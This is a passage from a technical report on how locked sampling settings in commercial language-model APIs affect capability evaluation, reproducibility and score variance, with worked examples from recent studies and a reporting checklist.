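In the two studies that varied both, prompting gave gains beyond those from temperature. Wang and colleagues chose temperature 0.9 for their ordinary models after testing values from 0 to 1.2, so the temperature was already fairly well chosen when PlanSearch gained 21 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on poems at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. Verbalized sampling gave a better balance of variety and quality than ordinary prompts, and changing the temperature improved it further. An evaluator who uses only prompts on a locked model could therefore miss some improvement from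 a different temperature.

Varied prompts are also a better replacement for a higher temperature than for a lower one. They can lead the model to ideas it rarely tries, but they can't make it choose the most likely token more often during a long calculation. For tasks with short answers, an evaluator can partly reduce this randomness by taking the most common answer from several attempts. If the model is right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote among five attempts is right 68% of the time. Voting is much harder for long programs or sequences of actions, because two correct attempts may look completely different.

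### Testing open-weight models as stand-ins

An evaluator can use an open-weight model to judge how well varying the prompts substitutes for varying the temperature. The evaluator first runs the test at the closed model's likely temperature and at several others, then repeats the run at the likely temperature with varied prompts. Suppose the open-weight model solves 20 extra problems at a different temperature. If it also solves 18 of them with varied prompts and the same total number of attempts, the evaluator has some reason to rely on varied prompts for the closed model. If it solves only three, the evaluator should assume that the closed model might solve more problems at other temperatures than varied prompts reveal.

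The stand-in should have similar success rates to the closed model on the test problems, because the best temperature depends on the problems that take about as many attempts to solve as the evaluator can run. A weaker open model may need an easier version of the test to match those rates. Even then, the two models may respond differently to temperature, since their training may differ. Testing several open models from different developers gives a range of results, and if that range is wide, it is risky to apply any one of them to the closed model.

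Open models used as stand-ins for the closed model are most useful for checking how sensitive a test is to temperature. If no open model's coverage changes much between temperatures 0.6 and 1.2, the fixed temperature is less of a concern for that test. Testing open models can't reveal an ability that only the closed model has.

### Negotiated access

A developer can remove a restriction for one customer and keep it for everyone else. Anthropic has offered such an exception for hidden reasoning. In its guide to extended thinking (copy of 23 April 2026), it tells customers who need the full reasoning of Claude 4 models, which it describes as rare cases, to contact its sales team. The offer does not cover sampling settings.

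Special access to a model doesn't necessarily include control over how it samples, as the lock on Mythos 5.2 shows. Evaluators who want that control should ask for it explicitly, including temperatures above 1 and a top-p of 1, which removes truncation. Log-probabilities would also help them estimate how likely rare outputs are. For tests of dangerous abilities, they may also need a version without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block certain requests. Opus 5.5 has these classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, and when one blocks an answer, the evaluator can't tell whether the model could have answered correctly.

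If the developer won't let the evaluator control the sampling settings, it could run the evaluator's test itself at several temperatures and return the number of successes for each problem. The drawbacks are that the developer sees the test questions and the evaluator has to trust the results. If one of the runs uses the public API's settings, the evaluator can partly check the results by repeating that run through the API and comparing the success rates.

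The evaluator could make a smaller request and ask the developer to state the exact temperature and top-p that the public model uses for both its reasoning and its answers. The evaluator still couldn't change these settings, but would know whether truncation might be excluding some answers altogether and which settings to use on an open-weight stand-in.

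## How do locked settings affect the comparison and reproduction of results?

Many published tables compare models that ran at different temperatures, because researchers could set the temperature they wanted for some models but not others. Readers then can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models and how much from the settings.

### When the model and the temperature change together

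*Distractor-Aware Truncation*, the study of long documents mentioned earlier, ran two Claude models at temperature 0, but that setting was not available for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The table gives scores out of 100 on the uncut documents. BABILong has 240 questions about facts scattered through unrelated text, and GraphWalks has 50 questions that require following links in a long list. Each cell has two scores because the researchers ran the uncut documents twice, apparently with identical prompts.

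| Model | Temperature | BABILong | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 19.6, 19.6 | 58.2, 53.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 33.3, 32.5 | 70.0, 70.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | API default | 71.7, 72.5 | 70.0, 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | API default | 92.1, 93.3 | 67.0, 66.0 |

Opus 4.7 beat Sonnet 4.6 by about 39 points on BABILong, which is far more than temperature usually changes a single-attempt score. The two were level on GraphWalks, but that doesn't show they are equally good at the task, because Sonnet might score a few points more or less at temperature 1, and nobody outside Anthropic can run Opus at 0.

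The study's main results avoid this problem because they compare each model with itself. When the researchers cut the documents to a quarter of their length by removing the middle, Opus lost 43 points on BABILong. Both scores were measured at the API's default temperature, so a difference in temperature can't explain the loss.

Comparing a model with and without thinking can't isolate the effect of thinking if the temperature also changes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without extended thinking. The API fixed the temperature at 1 with thinking on, and the study set it to 0.7 with thinking off, so any difference between the modes could come from the thinking, the temperature or both. Using 1 in both modes would have avoided this. The study used 0.7 in both modes for an open-weight Qwen3 model,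 which gives a cleaner comparison, though the thinking mode also had a higher output limit.

*System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) compared o1-preview with GPT-4o on a Dutch school mathematics exam. OpenAI had fixed o1-preview's temperature at 1, so the researchers ran GPT-4o at 1 too, to make the comparison fairer.

But the same temperature may not suit two models equally well. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and comparing the models at their best. Locked models can't be tuned this way, so a comparison table that uses tuned settings only for open-weight models will favour those models.

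Anyone can run every model at its provider's default, which shows what customers get if they change nothing. This is also better than setting temperature to 0 wherever a model allows it. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), a test on finance qualifications, used temperature 0 for reproducibility, with an exception for models such as GPT-5. The paper acknowledges that temperature 0 may weaken a model's reasoning. If so, the models that accepted the setting are at a disadvantage in its results table.

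### Settings that never reach the model

The researchers in these examples knew which of their models had not used the requested temperature. An evaluator may not know this if other software changes the request before it reaches the API.

OpenRouter ignores temperature values for Opus 4.7 that Anthropic's own API would reject. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* (copy of 30 June 2026) describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. According to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* (copy of June 2026), OpenRouter also ignores its own reasoning-effort setting on Opus 4.7 and controls effort through the verbosity setting instead. An evaluator who uses OpenRouter's reasoning-effort setting to compare "low" with "high" on Opus 4.7 is therefore running the same test twice.

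In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage, and asked each version five times. The paper describes all these calls as running at temperature zero, but according to an appendix, the setting had no effect on OpenAI's reasoning models. Although OpenAI's own API rejects the temperature setting, GPT-5.5 answered normally when Akimitsu sent it a temperature of 1.5 through OpenRouter on 17 June 2026.

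The main finding, that the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, holds despite this problem because it compares each model with itself. Another finding is more doubtful. Akimitsu reports that models without a reasoning mode tend to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models switch between answers. But many of the models without reasoning ran at temperature 0, while OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1 used their own defaults. Temperature could therefore explain some or all of the switching. Akimitsu replies that a model that changes its answer hasn't committed to one, whatever the cause. That fairly describes how the product behaves, but it doesn't show that reasoning causes the switching.

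A software library can also remove a setting before the request leaves the evaluator's computer. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for adding safety checks to applications, drops temperature and stop sequences from requests to OpenAI's reasoning models, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.openai_reasoning* (copy of June 2026). It leaves top-p for the caller to handle. Because the library edits a copy of the settings, an evaluator's program that logs the original will record a temperature that OpenAI never received.

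The code editor Cursor kept sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 on Amazon's Bedrock service, where the model does not accept one, so the requests failed. After a user reported the problem, Cursor's staff acknowledged the bug in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

Resellers can change the output limit as well as the sampling. Akimitsu found that OpenRouter spread requests for DeepSeek-R1 across companies with different output limits, about 4,000 tokens at one and 16,000 at another. A chain of thought that reaches the lower limit stops before the answer, and this happens most often on the hardest problems, where the model reasons longest. Akimitsu excluded low-limit companies for twelve models and retried any response that was still cut off.

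An evaluator can partly check whether a temperature setting reaches the model by finding a question whose short answer varies at the default setting, then asking it 20 times at temperature 0. If the answers vary just as much, the setting probably isn't reaching the model. Long responses are less useful for this check because they can differ even when a provider applies temperature 0 correctly. Akimitsu sent DeepSeek-R1 the same problem twice at temperature 0 and got the same answer with different derivations. That fits DeepSeek's statement that it ignores the setting, but doesn't confirm it.

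### How repeatable was temperature 0?

Researchers often chose temperature 0 because they wanted repeatable results, but it never guaranteed identical outputs, as Anthropic cautioned. Locking the temperature may therefore hinder reproduction less than it appears to.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) measured how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary at temperature 0. The lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, an open-weight, non-thinking model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two responses picked at random would be identical at most about 8% of the time. All 1,000 responses shared their first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New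 York City".

The variation comes from rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the resulting difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. A customer who sends the same request at a busy time and a quiet time may therefore get two different answers.

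Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the order of calculation no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 responses were then identical. The change made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, the fastest repeatable version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

Reasoning models are likely to vary more than other models because their responses are longer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can change a reasoning model's chain of thought and its accuracy. These differences can come from changes in batch size or in the number and version of the GPUs (the processors that run the model), none of which an API customer controls.

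Temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable results. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Haiku 4.5's scores on two GraphWalks runs at temperature 0 differed by 4.4 points, while Opus 4.7's scores at its default setting differed by 0.1. Two runs per model are too few to show which setting gives more consistent results, and temperature 0 normally reduces variation, so locked settings still make results somewhat less repeatable.

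A provider could offer repeatable output without unlocking the temperature. Sampling uses a stream of random numbers, and starting it from the same number, called a seed, produces the same stream every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, an open-source program for running models, can repeat an output at temperatures above 0 if each request has a seed and the operations don't depend on the batch size, with an average slowdown of about 34%. But according to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers' APIs either have no seed setting or don't keep outputs the same when the infrastructure changes.

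Even with full control of sampling, researchers can't repeat a test on a model the provider has withdrawn. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* reports tests of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro on physics questions at temperature 0.7, and a later repeat at 1, the temperature Google recommends. By then Google had deprecated Gemini 3 Pro, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between Flash and Pro shrank but didn't disappear, and the researchers can't separate the effect of temperature on Pro from the effect of the newer model.

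### How much do scores move between runs?

Since exact repetition is rarely possible, an evaluator needs to know how much a score changes by chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small open-weight reasoning models 20 times each with different seeds. They report standard deviations between runs (the typical distance from the average) of 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and AMC 2023, which has 40. When they later tested more models with settings tuned for each, the standard deviation was at most 8.9 points on AIME 2024 and usually below 2 points on MATH-500, which has 500 questions.

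Newer studies report less variation, but results still vary most on small tests. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports standard deviations over eight runs of less than 5 points on AIME, less than 2 on the GPQA science questions, and less than 0.5 on its other tests. For *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, almost 90% of results varied by less than one point over three runs. Results varied most on a 100-question test, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points.

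Scores also vary with the hardware and evaluation software. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even after averaging over several seeds. Switching to a different evaluation program changed one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%. An evaluator who fails to reproduce a score from a locked API therefore can't assume that the provider has changed the model or its sampling.

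### A confidence interval for 30 questions

A score also depends on which questions are in the test. If each of *n* questions gets *R* attempts, the squared standard error of the average score is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w/R}{n}$$

Here σ_b² is the variance of the success rates between questions, and μ_w is the average variance between attempts at the same question. More attempts per question shrink only the second term.

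Hochlehnert and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The variance between runs is 0.048², or 0.0023. Multiplying this by 30 questions gives 0.069, the average variance between runs on a single question (μ_w). A single right-or-wrong answer has a total variance of 0.287 × 0.713 = 0.205. The remaining 0.136 is the variance between questions in the model's chance of answering correctly (σ_b²). A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

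| Attempts per question | Margin for the same 30 questions | Margin for new questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±9.4 points | ±16.2 points |
| 10 | ±3.0 points | ±13.5 points |
| 100 | ±0.9 points | ±13.2 points |

With ten attempts per question, the model's average on these 30 questions is probably between about 26% and 32%. Its average on similar questions could be between about 15% and 42%. These ranges are approximate because the standard deviation is estimated from only ten runs.

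By the same arithmetic, a perfectly repeatable score would help little. If greedy decoding were exact and also gave 28.7%, every repeat of the test would produce the same score, but the margin for new questions would stay at 16.2 points. Ten sampled attempts give a smaller margin, so a lock that forces evaluators to sample can lead to a better estimate if they repeat the test.

Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the variance between problems and between runs for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. Repeated runs could narrow the intervals for new problems by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to rank. Zhou recommends two or three runs to measure the variation, since further precision must come mostly from adding problems. Hochlehnert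 and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests such as AIME. The recommendations differ partly because Zhou considers the cost of adding problems, while AIME 2024 has only 30.

### What a report should state

The table lists the information a reader needs to interpret a score from a model with locked settings. The example is a hypothetical test of Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter, with the numbers above as its results.

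| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Setting requested | Temperature 0, top-p not set |
| Setting applied | Unknown, presumably the default, since OpenRouter ignores temperature on this model |
| Source of the default | Anthropic's API reference (copy of September 2025), which gives 1 but predates the model |
| Date and exact model version | 15 June 2026, with the full model identifier |
| Attempts per question | 10 |
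| Score and interval | 28.7%, ±3.0 points for these 30 questions and ±13.5 for similar ones |
| Intermediaries | OpenRouter, the company that ran the model, and any library that edits requests |

Some researchers already report some of the settings their models ran with. The software behind *Distractor-Aware Truncation* stores each result with the temperature actually used and the exact model version that the API returned. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, includes a table showing whether each provider accepted a temperature setting. GPT-5.6 on Bedrock rejected it in August 2026, while the other models ran at temperature 0.

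*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports requesting temperature 0.5 for every model. It also reports that OpenAI's reasoning models accept only 1, that Kimi K2.5's developer fixes its temperature, and that the service used to reach the models does not report the value it applied to Kimi. Readers therefore know that 0.5 was only the requested temperature, which a log of the requests alone would not have shown.
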